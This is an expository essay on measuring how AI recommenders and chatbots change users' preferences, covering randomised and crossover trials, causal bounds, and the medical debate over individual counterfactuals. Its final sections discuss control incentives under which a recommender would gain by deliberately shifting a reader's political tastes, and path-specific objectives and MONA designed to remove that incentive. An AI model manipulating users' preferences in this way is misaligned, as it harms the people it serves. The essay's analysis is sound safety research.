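Many AI systems make random choices. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and a recommender may pick at random among several good candidates. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each such choice as a "micro experiment" on one person. To use it, an analyst needs a record of at least one item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was compared with the one it showed.

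Suppose the app shortlists two items for each reader and shows one of them, with equal chances. For 1,000 keen readers, both items are columns. For 1,000 readers with no interest in politics, both are news reports. For another 1,000 readers, the shortlist has one of each. The outcome is whether someone wants to read a column the next day:

| Shortlist | Shown a column | Shown a report |
|---|---|---|
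| Two columns | 70% | – |
| One of each | 45% | 40% |
| Two reports | – | 10% |

An ordinary log records only what each reader saw. In that log, 62% of the people who saw a column want one the next day, compared with 20% of those who saw a report, a gap of 42 points. But the app showed columns mostly to people who already liked them. Only the middle row contains an experiment, and the effect there is 5 points. In general, if $V = 1$ means that the item shown was a column and $V^N = 1$ means that the alternative was, the effect is

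$$E[Y \mid V = 1, V^N = 0] - E[Y \mid V = 0, V^N = 1]$$

When the app isn't equally likely to show a reader the column or the report, the analyst weights each reader by one over the probability of being shown what they saw. If the app shows the column 80% of the time and the report 20%, someone who saw the report counts four times as much as someone who saw the column.

The same method works for chatbots. The log omits whatever prompted Ruth to ask her question, but this doesn't matter because the method compares answers to the same question. The analyst can have the model generate a second answer without showing it to her. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the analyst can generate several more answers and count how many have the feature of interest, such as a friendly tone.

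Regenerating the answers requires the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as in the original conversation. Athey and colleagues suggest checking the regenerated answers against the original ones. If 70% of the regenerated answers for a group of users are friendly, about 70% of those users should have received a friendly answer originally.

The estimate covers only people for whom the system might have done either thing, so it excludes the keen readers above, who would have seen a column whichever item the app picked. It also measures the effect of friendly answers as the system writes them, which includes the effect of extra length if those answers tend to be longer.

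A more serious limitation for the question about Ruth's year is that each of these experiments changes only one exposure. The effects of single exposures need not add up to the effect of a year. In the earlier two-round example with curious and settled readers, a recommendation in the second half of the year raises the share who prefer commentary by 20 percentage points. A recommendation in the first half, after which the app runs as usual, raises it by about 13. The sum is about 33, but a full year of recommendations raises the share by only 28 points compared with a year without any.

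The extra 5 points come from counting part of the effect of the later recommendations twice. Early recommendations make people curious, and the app then recommends more commentary to them in the second half. The effect of those additional recommendations is included in both the effect of the early recommendations and the 20 points for the later ones. If the experimenter gives nobody recommendations in the second half, the effect of the early ones is 8 points, and 8 plus 20 is 28. This sum is correct only because, in this example, late recommendations affect curious and settled readers equally.

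Short-run experiments also don't measure how long each effect lasts. Suppose one recommended column raises a reader's chance of preferring commentary the next day by a tenth of a percentage point. If half of the remaining effect disappears each day, a year of daily columns raises that chance by about 0.2 points. If the effects are permanent and add up, the total is 36.5 points. An experiment that measures the outcome only on the next day gives the same result in both cases.

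### Taking the assistant away

A *crossover trial* gives each person both treatments, one after the other. It works well for treatments that wear off, such as painkillers, but it can underestimate a permanent effect. Suppose half the readers get the list for a year and then recommendations, the other half get them in the opposite order, and recommendations change preferences permanently. In the first group, 40% prefer commentary after the list and 60% after recommendations. In the second, 60% prefer it after recommendations and still 60% after the list. The average over both groups is 60% with recommendations and 50% with the list, so the trial finds only half of the true effect of 20 percentage points.

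In a crossover trial, a break between the two treatments helps only if people's preferences return to where they would have been, and nobody knows in advance how long that takes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people spent less than an hour in a session that included conversations with a chatbot, and rated how immoral eight events were. When they rated the same events again about two weeks later, the study found that the changes had lasted. A trial with a one-week break would have started its second half with people whose values had already changed.

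For the same reason, taking an AI away from people who have used it doesn't show what they would have been like if they had never used it. Suppose Ruth's interest in commentary, on a scale from 0 to 100, would have been 52 after a year with the list. It is 70 after a year with the assistant, and it falls to 68 after the company removes the assistant for a month. Comparing her with someone who keeps the assistant and stays at 70 gives a *withdrawal effect* of 2, but the full effect of the year with the assistant is 18. We would expect a small withdrawal effect whether the assistant had done nothing or had changed her permanently.

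There is evidence that this happens on real platforms. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the 3,759 who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off changed both by about a point, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

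One explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, but Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests that this doesn't show the algorithm is harmless.

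But the two groups on X already differed before the study. The algorithmic feed was the default, and users in one group had chosen to opt out of it. They may be easier or harder to influence than other users, which could explain some of the asymmetry. Some of them had probably also used the algorithm earlier. The cleanest design assigns people at random when they first sign up, as in the news app trial. However, this design takes a full year to measure a year's effect, and it doesn't work for existing users.

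### Readers who leave, and readers who find another AI

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if people drop out. Suppose a tenth of the readers with recommendations never answer the December survey, and 60% of those who do answer prefer commentary. The group's true share is 54% if none of the missing readers prefer commentary and 64% if all of them do. If everyone in the list group answers, the effect is between 14 and 24 percentage points.

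That range widens quickly as more people drop out. If a fifth of each group is missing, the effect could be anywhere between −4 and 36 points. Dropout in the X experiment was about that high, at 22.7% among people who had to change feeds and 20.9% among the rest. Gauthier and colleagues checked whether selective dropout could account for their findings and concluded it couldn't. Such checks are worth doing, but they rely on what researchers know about the people who left, while the worst-case range allows for any outcome among them.

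People may also stay in the study without keeping to their assigned treatment. About 85% of the participants on X reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed they were assigned, regardless of which feed they used. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but it generally makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect of using the feed.

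Experiments with AI assistants are hard to control because people in the control group can easily use another one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which 60 "baseline" users were told to use the internet and AI as they normally would. Such a group represents ordinary life, including whatever AI people normally use.

Suppose a quarter of the readers with the list start using a rival assistant, which affects them as the app's own assistant would have. The list group would then end the year at 45% instead of 40%, and the measured effect would be 15 points instead of 20. The 15 is still the right figure for deciding whether to withdraw this one assistant. An auditor who wants the effect of having any such assistant can divide 15 by the 75-percentage-point difference in use between the groups, which gives 20. That calculation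 assumes that the coin affects preferences only by changing whether people use an assistant, and that it doesn't matter which one they use. Even then, the 20 applies only to the three-quarters of readers whom the coin kept away from AI, and those who sought out a rival may be the ones an assistant would have changed most.

### Making a reader's choices fail

Experiments can also help to choose between psychological models that ordinary behaviour can't separate, if the experimenter can find a treatment for which the models predict different responses. For example, hiding all columns for a week would distinguish readers with fixed tastes from readers who form habits, in the simple version of that problem. Biechy and colleagues designed such a test for confirmation bias.

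Suppose Ruth is confident that the columnist Adams is good, and the app serves her a run of Adams's worst columns. If she is unbiased, she will lower her opinion and turn to someone else. If she has a strong confirmation bias, she will find reasons to think the columns were fine and keep reading Adams. Biechy and colleagues prove that, when the bias is strong enough and the reader starts out confident enough, an observer can tell the two types apart from the next choice alone, and can make the chance of error as small as desired by making the run long enough. The proof assumes that both types start the run with the same beliefs.

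In Biechy and colleagues' main simulation, the guarantee required 260 failures, but 16 were enough to make the two types' choices almost completely different. The simulated users first expect the tested option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed only 23% of the time, which is worse than the alternatives. The biased user at first recognises only about 3 in 10,000 failures, so it counts all 16 as successes and its expectation rises to about 95%. Few real readers can be that biased. When the researchers weakened the bias, the two types behaved more alike, and in some cases the test had not separated them after 600 rounds.

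The test can also miss a fixed misperception. Suppose Ruth never mistakes a bad column for a good one, but fails to appreciate a quarter of the good ones. If 80% of Adams's columns are good, she will think that 60% are, just like an unbiased reader of a columnist whose columns really are 60% good. When the app serves only bad columns, both readers see them as bad and react in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no scheme of forced failures can tell these two readers apart. They leave open what would work for someone who also mistakes some bad columns for good ones, like the biased reader in the earlier example.

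Real people could also fail or pass the test for other reasons. Ruth might keep reading Adams out of habit, or stop because the app has annoyed her. Biechy and colleagues say randomised controls would be needed to distinguish a change of belief from fatigue, annoyance or distrust.

The test puts everyone who takes it through repeated failures, including people with no bias. A gentler version, which waits for users to pick the option themselves and then makes it fail, took 27 rounds and reduced the average number of failures for an unbiased user from 16.1 to 9.6. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for a real product, and think experimenters should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend testing only consenting volunteers, in low-stakes settings, with real evidence against their beliefs. For the news app, that could mean showing volunteers genuine corrections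 to columns they had admired. If a reader gives up on Adams as a result, the experiment has revealed something about how she handles evidence, but it has also changed her preferences.

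## Why one person's path remains uncertain after a perfect experiment

In the trial of the news app, 60% of readers with the assistant came to prefer commentary, compared with 40% of readers with the list. Suppose the trial was flawless. Millions of people took part, nobody dropped out, and everyone answered honestly. The 20-point average effect is then exact, but it doesn't tell us how many readers the assistant changed. Two very different populations would give the same result:

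| What the assistant does to the reader | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns them towards commentary | 20% | 60% |
| Turns them away from commentary | 0% | 40% |
| Nothing: they would prefer commentary either way | 40% | 0% |
| Nothing: they would not prefer commentary either way | 40% | 0% |
| **Prefer commentary with the assistant** | 60% | 60% |
| **Prefer commentary with the list** | 40% | 40% |

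The assistant changes one reader in five in the first population and every reader in the second. The trial can't distinguish the two populations, because each reader spends the year with either the assistant or the list, not both.

### How wide the range is

Let $b$ be the share of readers the assistant turns towards commentary, $h$ the share it turns away, and $s$ the share who would prefer commentary either way. The trial gives two equations:

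$$b + s = 0.6, \qquad h + s = 0.4$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the average effect, $b - h = 0.2$. Since $h$ can't be negative, $b$ is at least 0.2, and since $s$ can't be negative, $b$ is at most 0.6. The assistant therefore turned between 20% and 60% of readers towards commentary and between 0% and 40% away from it.

Of the readers who had the assistant, 60% now prefer commentary. For any one of them, the chance that the assistant caused that preference is $b$ divided by 60%, which lies between one third and one. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this range.

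Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) prove in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that when one variable directly affects another, even the results of every possible experiment don't determine what share of people would have one outcome under one treatment and a different outcome under the other. Their proof compares two models, each with three equally common types of people. In the first model, one type has the outcome only when treated, and the other two have it only when untreated. In the second, one type always has the outcome, one has it only when untreated, and one never has it. In both models, a third of people have the outcome if everyone is treated and two thirds if nobody is. But the share who have it only when treated is a third in the first model and zero in the second.

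The range shrinks to a single number in extreme cases. If nobody would prefer commentary when given the list, then everyone who prefers it when given the assistant does so because of the assistant. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that a trial alone narrows the range to a single number only when one of the treatments makes the outcome certain, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs".

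### What readers' traits and the app's logs add

The analyst can narrow the range by recording something about readers before the trial starts. The earlier log example with curious and settled readers had the same averages as this trial. Among curious readers, 70% preferred commentary with recommendations and 50% without. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of curious readers must prefer commentary either way, so the assistant can have turned at most 50% of them towards it. Among settled readers, the figures were 50% and 30%, so the assistant can have turned at most the 50% who preferred commentary with recommendations. The range for $b$ narrows from 20–60% to 20–50%, which rules out the second population.

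A better predictor of people's preferences narrows the range further. In the trial, 75% of keen readers preferred commentary with the assistant and 65% with the list, compared with 45% and 15% of other readers. By the same reasoning, at most 35% of keen readers and 45% of the others would prefer commentary with the assistant but not with the list, so the overall range is 20–40%.

Confounded logs can help even when the analyst knows nothing about the readers. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) illustrates this with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug could do nothing, or it could save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Now suppose that nobody dies when patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The drug must then affect whether some patients survive, because if it did nothing, 10% would still die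 whatever they chose.

In the news app, the app makes the choice. In the logs, it gave recommendations to half of the readers, and 66% of those preferred commentary, compared with 34% of the readers it passed over. The trial shows that 40% of all readers would prefer commentary with the list. That 40% is the average of 34% for the readers the app would pass over and an unknown figure for those it would pick, so the unknown figure is 46%. By the same reasoning, 54% of the readers it would pass over would prefer commentary with recommendations:

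| | With recommendations | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Readers the app would pick | 66% | 46% |
| Readers the app would pass over | 54% | 34% |

In both rows, the assistant turned at most 54% of readers towards commentary, so the range for $b$ is 20–54%. The app's choice works like a recorded trait because it partly reveals who was curious. If the analyst already knows who was curious, these logs provide no further information.

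Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived a general formula for combining the two sources in 2000. Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the shares who would prefer commentary if everyone had the assistant or everyone had the list. The lower limit on $b$ is the largest of

$$0, \quad p_1 - p_0, \quad P(Y{=}1) - p_0, \quad p_1 - P(Y{=}1)$$

and the upper limit is the smallest of

$$p_1, \quad 1 - p_0, \quad P(A{=}1, Y{=}1) + P(A{=}0, Y{=}0), \quad p_1 - p_0 + P(A{=}1, Y{=}0) + P(A{=}0, Y{=}1)$$

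The probabilities that contain $A$ or $Y$ come from the logs. In this example, the lower candidates are 0, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the upper candidates are 0.60, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.54. For a reader the app picked who then came to prefer commentary, the chance that the recommendations caused that preference is between 30% (0.20 out of 0.66) and 82% (0.54 out of 0.66).

This method requires the trial and the logs to cover the same kind of people, and the treatment to work the same way whether someone chose it or an experimenter imposed it. Dawid and Senn think it highly implausible that medical trials and observational studies cover the same kind of people. They cite an arthritis study in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways at the start,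 and even the patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in each part. Mueller and Pearl concede that taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that change how patients respond.

An app company is in a better position because it can run the trial on a random sample of its ordinary users during the same months the logs cover. It still has to survey everyone about their December preferences.

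### Assuming that nobody is pushed the other way

The range narrows most if we assume that the assistant never turns anyone away from commentary. Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*. It sets $h$ to zero, so $b$ is exactly 20%, and the chance that the assistant caused a treated reader's preference for commentary is exactly one third.

The 14% chance calculated for Ruth at the start relied on this assumption. In that model, a single number, her resistance to commentary, determined what she would prefer with the assistant and with the list, and the assistant could only make her more likely to prefer commentary. Without that assumption, the model's rates for keen readers (70% with the assistant and 60% with the list) allow any chance from 14% to 57%, so the original answer was the lowest possible.

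Monotonicity is hard to believe for preferences. A year of recommended columns might persuade some readers to prefer commentary and put others off it. Monotonicity can also hold for one baseline and fail for another. When the earlier example used a random feed as the baseline, the assistant raised the share who preferred commentary from 55% to 70% among keen readers but lowered it from 35% to 30% among the rest. The average effect was 5 points in favour of commentary, but the assistant must have turned at least 2.5% of all readers away from it.

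That example also suggests a test. Monotonicity is false if the average effect is negative in any group defined from information recorded before the trial. Mueller and Pearl give another test, which requires the share of readers who prefer commentary in the logs to lie between the two shares in the trial. The news app passes, since 50% is between 40% and 60%. But it would also pass if the assistant had turned 54% of readers towards commentary and 34% away from it, so passing is weak evidence for monotonicity.

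*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proposes a weaker assumption for cases where outcomes depend partly on chance. Under *stochastic monotonicity*, the assistant never lowers anyone's probability of coming to prefer commentary, but by chance someone may still fail to develop that preference with the assistant when they would have developed it with the list. Suppose every reader has a 60% chance of preferring commentary with the assistant and a 40% chance with the list, and the two outcomes are independent. Then 36% of readers would prefer commentary only with the assistant (0.6 × 0.6), and 16% only with the list (0.4 × 0.4), even though the assistant raises everyone's probability of preferring commentary.

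Under this assumption, their bounds imply that at most 20% of the readers in the trial would prefer commentary only if they had the list, so the range for $b$ is 20–40%. The assumption seems to reflect more fairly what we might know about an assistant that recommends columns, although it still rules out readers whom a year of columns would reliably put off.

### Replaying a year with the same luck or new luck

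The uncertainty grows when preferences develop over several steps. As with a single outcome, we infer the person's noise from what happened, change the policy, and replay the year. But we also have to decide what happens to the noise once the replayed year departs from the real one.

Suppose a reader was settled in January, got recommendations all year, had become curious by July, and preferred commentary in December. In the earlier two-round example, a settled reader has a 50% chance of becoming curious by July with recommendations and a 10% chance without. With recommendations in the second half of the year, curious readers have a 70% chance of coming to prefer commentary. Without them, the chance is 50% for curious readers and 30% for settled readers.

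Suppose first that the reader would have had the same luck without recommendations. We can represent her luck in each half of the year as a number between 0 and 1, with low numbers favouring commentary. Her first number was below 0.5, because she became curious. To become curious without recommendations, she would have needed a number below 0.1, which has a 20% chance. Her second number was below 0.7, because she was curious by then and came to prefer commentary. To come to prefer it without recommendations, she would have needed a number below 0.5 if she had become curious (a 71% chance) or below 0.3 if she had stayed settled (a 43% chance). Altogether, there is a 49% chance that she would have preferred commentary without recommendations.

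Now suppose a different year would have brought new luck. She would then have a 10% chance of becoming curious and a 90% chance of staying settled, so her chance of coming to prefer commentary would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 32%.

Both calculations use the same probabilities, so they fit the same logs and predict the same result for every experiment. If luck in the first half of the year is independent of luck in the second, the answer could be anywhere from 0% to 49%. It is 49% if her luck would have been the same without recommendations, because that makes the two years as alike as possible. The answer falls to 0% if the events that led her to like commentary when she had recommendations would have put her off it without them.

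The more reasonable choice depends on what the noise represents. The election would have happened anyway, and Ruth's brother would probably have sent her the same columns, so a replay should keep them. But if she warmed to commentary because she read one brilliant column on a good day, a year with the list would have given her different stories on different days. Real noise mixes both kinds in unknown proportions.

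The method Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 for counterfactual preferences draws new random outcomes for the whole year, even where the replay matches what happened. If we used it to replay Ruth's year with the assistant she actually had, it would give a 70% chance of the preference we already know she formed.

### Bounds when the person's state is hidden

An analyst who doesn't want to choose between old luck and new luck can compute the whole range of possible answers. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) does this for a problem with the same structure as Ruth's. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's breast cancer scans, and she dies. A court wants to know the chance that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. Nobody observes how the disease develops, just as nobody observes Ruth's preferences during the year.

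The method first draws 100 possible histories of the disease that fit the patient's record. It then switches to the policy of paying for every scan. Finally, an optimisation program searches over every way the patient's luck under one policy could be related to her luck under the other, and finds the highest and lowest chances of survival.

They apply it to two patients. The first had one clear scan, then no more scans, and died without a diagnosis. Her chance of surviving with regular scans fell within a range about 10 percentage points wide, all of it above 85%. The second patient started treatment after a scan found invasive cancer, but died shortly after the scan. In this model, only about 1% of patients with treated invasive cancer die within six months, compared with about 15% of those without treatment, so her death suggests an unusually aggressive cancer. The range for her chance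 of survival was wide, with a lower limit close to zero.

Extra assumptions narrow these ranges considerably. *Counterfactual stability* is the assumption that if a change of policy raises the probability of what happened by at least as large a factor as the probability of some alternative, the person would not have switched to that alternative. It narrowed the first patient's range to about 5 points. *Pathwise monotonicity*, the assumption that a better policy would not have made the patient worse off, narrowed it to about 1 point. Either assumption also made the second patient's range much narrower.

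Haugh and Singal warn that counterfactual stability needs to be justified by knowledge of the subject, and that it can permit outcomes it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment leaves the share of bad outcomes at 20%, lowers the share of middling ones from 30% to 20%, and raises the share of good ones from 50% to 60%. Stability still allows that a patient who had a middling outcome without the treatment would have had a bad one with it, because middling outcomes became less common and bad ones did not. Earlier researchers often reported a single answer from one convenient model that satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal found that other models that also satisfy it give different answers.

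These ranges also depend on knowing how often the disease moves from each stage to the next and how accurate the scans are. Haugh and Singal took those probabilities from medical data. For Ruth, the analyst would have to estimate the corresponding probabilities with a choice model, whose results are themselves uncertain. It is also much safer to assume that early treatment doesn't make a cancer worse than to assume that a recommendation never puts anyone off.

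### Preferences measured on a scale

If the survey records a score instead of whether a reader prefers commentary, the analyst might hope to narrow the range by assuming that small differences between people lead to small differences in their scores. *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) proves that this smoothness assumption does not narrow the range if at least two hidden factors affect the score.

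Suppose readers' scores for interest in commentary are spread evenly from 0 to 80 with the list and from 20 to 100 with the assistant. Ruth has the assistant and scores 70, higher than 62.5% of her group. If a single hidden factor determines the scores, she would have scored 50 with the list if everyone kept the same rank, or 30 if the ranks reversed. With two or more hidden factors, her expected score with the list could be anywhere from 0 to 80, however smooth the functions relating those factors to scores are.

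We can picture the hidden factors as a map on which every reader has a location. The readers who score 70 with the assistant, including Ruth, lie along one contour line. A second set of contours shows what everyone would score with the list. If those contours can bend as sharply as we like, we can draw them so that Ruth's entire line falls in the region of very high scores, or of very low ones. The overall distribution of scores stays the same either way, so no experiment could detect the difference.

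Melnychuk and colleagues therefore propose a limit on how sharply the contours can bend. Any such limit gives a range narrower than 0 to 80. Even if all the contours are straight, Ruth's expected score could be anywhere from 30 to 50. The analyst can't learn the right limit from the data, so they have to choose one or report how the range changes with the limit. Computing the exact range for a given limit is also infeasible, and Melnychuk and colleagues' approximation is sometimes too narrow.

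### Whether decisions need individual counterfactuals

Statisticians disagree about whether this matters for decisions. Mueller and Pearl argue that it does, using the example of a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results are the same for men and women. But when patients choose for themselves, men fare differently from women, and with these numbers the combined bounds shrink to single values. The drug saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl say a man should know about this danger before he decides. They add that if doctors could find a marker for the men the drug would kill, and withhold the drug from them, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

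Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". A doctor who knows only that the patient is a man should compare the survival rates, 49% with the drug and 21% without it, and prescribe the drug. A more cautious doctor might prescribe it only if the chance of saving a patient is more than three times the chance of killing him. Because 49% is less than three times 21%, men would then go untreated and only 21% of them would survive. No rule that uses the same information saves more lives than comparing the averages. Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened to a particular patient, unless the universe is deterministic.

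The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that analyses with and without individual counterfactuals always agree about whether a treatment is harmful. In Mueller and Pearl's example, among men who would choose not to take the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. An analyst who compared average outcomes within that group would find the danger without using individual counterfactuals.

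A range can guide a decision without shrinking to a single number. With an average effect of 28 points, the cautious doctor's rule allows treatment whenever the drug kills fewer than 14% of patients. Dawid and Senn use figures that leave this share anywhere between 0% and 12% to show how little the method determines. Watson and Beckers point out that even 12% is low enough for the cautious doctor to prescribe the drug. In their own example, the data allow up to 16%, and stochastic monotonicity lowers the limit to 11.5%, which settles the decision.

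The remaining disagreement is about values. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) contrasts a patient who cares only about the outcome with one who also cares about what would have happened otherwise. The first needs only average outcomes for similar patients, while the second needs to know the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the second kind of preference is coherent and argues that statisticians should not tell people which kind to have.

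In the news app example, a company that cares only about how many readers end up preferring commentary needs only the 20-point average. Dawid and Senn are right about that decision. But a company that wants to avoid changing its readers' preferences in either direction needs to know whether the assistant changed 20% of them or all of them, and the average is consistent with both.

Ruth wants to know what the assistant did to her during a year that is already over. She isn't deciding on a treatment, so the argument about saving more lives doesn't apply to her question. Mueller and Pearl note that Dawid himself has studied, with Monica Musio, how to bound the probability that a past treatment caused an observed outcome. But his doubt about whether such a fact exists applies to Ruth's question too.

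## Isolating the effects that do not run through preferences

A recommendation can get the news app a click by putting a column where Ruth will see it or by making her want columns more. A designer may accept the first effect but not the second. To train the app accordingly, the designer can score each action by its return under baseline preferences, meaning those Ruth would have had if the app had taken a default action.

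That score combines the same person's outcomes under two actions, so even a perfect trial may not determine it. How much the designer can learn depends on the causal paths through which the action affects that person's preferences.

### Cutting preferences out of the objective

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world at step $t$ into two parts. The *delicate* part, $Z_t$, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One of their examples is political beliefs. In the news app, the delicate part would be readers' preferences. The ordinary part, $S_t$, is everything else, such as which newsletters Ruth gets and how often she opens the app.

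A system has a *control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable would raise its objective. A causal graph shows where this is possible: there has to be a chain of arrows from the action to the variable and on to the reward. An ordinary recommender has such chains through both parts of the state. To break the chains through preferences, Farquhar and colleagues cut two kinds of arrow:

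| Arrow | Example | In the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Action to ordinary state | A recommendation gets Ruth to subscribe to a newsletter | Kept |
| Action to preferences | The praise in a recommendation makes her want columns | Cut |
| Ordinary state to preferences | Reading the newsletter gives her a taste for columns | Cut |
| Preferences to ordinary state | She likes columns, so she opens the app more often | Kept |
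| Both parts of the state to reward | She clicks because the column is there and she wants it | Kept |

Cutting only the direct arrow from the action to Ruth's preferences wouldn't be enough, because the system could still change them indirectly by getting her to subscribe to a newsletter that influences what she wants.

Cutting these arrows doesn't freeze her preferences. They carry the influence of a default action $\bar a$ instead of the influence of the action $a$ that the designer is scoring. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only the part of the action's effect that travels along the remaining arrows. Their Proposition 1 shows that, apart from a constant, it equals

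$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}, a}(\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and, as before, $\pi$ is the policy for later actions and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the baseline path of preferences. With a complete model of Ruth, the designer could compute it in four steps:

1. Fix the noise.
2. Run the model with the default action and record how her preferences develop.
3. Run it again with the same noise and the action $a$, but overwrite her preferences with the recorded ones.
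4. Add up the reward from this second run.

The recorded preferences are the same whatever $a$ is, so no action can score higher by changing Ruth's actual preferences. The system may still change those as a side effect. If Ruth would like columns anyway, the system will recommend them, and reading them may strengthen her taste for them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the method safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning it is unlikely to go wrong unless something deliberately influences it.

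*MONA* (2025) removes some of the same incentives without a counterfactual, by training a system to optimise one step at a time. It proves that such a system has a control incentive over the next state but not over later ones. The system would therefore have no incentive to spend months changing Ruth's tastes. But the next state includes an action's immediate effect on her preferences, which the path-specific objective also excludes and *MONA* does not.

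### Scoring a single decision

Suppose the reward arrives right after the action. The action affects $S_1$ and $Z_1$ separately, so the designer only has to cut the arrow from the action to $Z_1$. The score then depends on the joint distribution of $S_1(a)$, the ordinary state after the action, and $Z_1(\bar a)$, the preferences after the default action.

The earlier example of readers who might stop opening the app had this form. If 60% would still open it after a year with the assistant and 40% would prefer commentary after a year with the list, both could be true of anywhere from 0% to 40% of readers. *Cross-world independence* selects one value from the range. It is the assumption that a person's outcome under one action tells us nothing about a different outcome of theirs under another action:

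$$S_1(a) \perp Z_1(\bar a)$$

This gives the 24% from before. But keen readers are probably more likely than others both to open the app and to prefer commentary. If the app recorded who was keen, the analyst needs the assumption only within each group. Suppose 80% of keen readers and 40% of the others would open the app after a year with the assistant. As before, 60% of keen readers and 20% of the others would prefer commentary after a year with the list. Then 48% of keen readers and 8% of the others would do both, or 28% overall.

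No study design can verify cross-world independence, because nobody can observe the same person under both actions (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018, *Graphical models for mediation analysis*). Researchers can also easily assume it by accident, because any structural causal model with mutually independent noise terms implies it. Farquhar and colleagues include independent noise terms in their definition of a model. Steen and Vansteelandt contrast such models with "single world" models, which are limited to claims that experiments could in principle check.

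### The recanting witness

Over more than one step, the ordinary state can also change preferences, and cross-world independence is no longer enough. Avin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Patients treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We would have to use the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT when calculating its direct effect on survival, but the pneumonia they would have without AZT when calculating its effect on antibiotics.

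Avin and colleagues call a variable like the pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it changes its story from one path to another. Formally, a variable $W$ other than the action is a recanting witness if all of the following hold:

- A chain of kept arrows leads from the action to $W$.
- A chain of kept arrows leads from $W$ to the outcome.
- Another chain from $W$ to the outcome includes a cut arrow.

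Even every possible experiment would not identify the path-specific effect if a recanting witness exists. Without one, experiments identify the effect, provided that the noise terms are independent. For example, AZT also causes headaches, but in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers that patients take for them. We can therefore identify how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it.

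Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but state it backwards, writing that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. They still reach the right conclusion because they name a witness in their own model, $S_1$, the ordinary state after the action. $S_1$ affects later rewards through the later ordinary state, along arrows they keep, and through later preferences, along an arrow they cut. So $S_1$ has to take its value under $a$ along the arrows they keep and its value under $\bar a$ along the one they cut.

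### Two kinds of reader that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose the app asks new readers to choose between a politics newsletter and a sport newsletter. It lists sport first by default, and the designer wants to score the action of listing politics first. Half of readers choose politics whichever order they see. A month later, every reader prefers the topic of the newsletter they get. The app earns one point for each reader whose newsletter matches their preference.

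In the notation above, $S$ is the newsletter the reader chooses, and each of the two newsletters has probability 1/2 under either action. The preference $Z$ copies $S$, and the reward is 1 if $S$ and $Z$ match. The path-specific objective compares the newsletter a reader would choose if politics were listed first with the preference the same reader would have developed if sport were listed first.

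In one hypothetical population, readers know which topic they want and ignore the order. Each would choose the same newsletter either way, so everyone's newsletter matches their baseline preference and the objective is 1. In a second population, half the readers always pick the top item in a list and the other half always pick the bottom one. Changing the order changes everyone's newsletter, so nobody's newsletter matches their baseline preference and the objective is 0.

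Every experiment gives the same results in both populations. If the company randomises the order, half the readers in each group choose politics. If it assigns newsletters at random, all readers come to prefer the topic they were sent. If it could also set readers' preferences, it would earn a point whenever a reader's preference matched her newsletter. Asking the same reader again with the other order wouldn't tell the company which population it has, since she would remember her first answer and might already have read the newsletter.

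The difference could change what the system should do. The default order scores 1 in both populations. Suppose a sponsor offered the app a payment worth 0.1 points per reader to list politics first. With the payment, the politics-first order would score 1.1 in the first population and 0.1 in the second, so the system should list politics first in the first population and keep the default order in the second.

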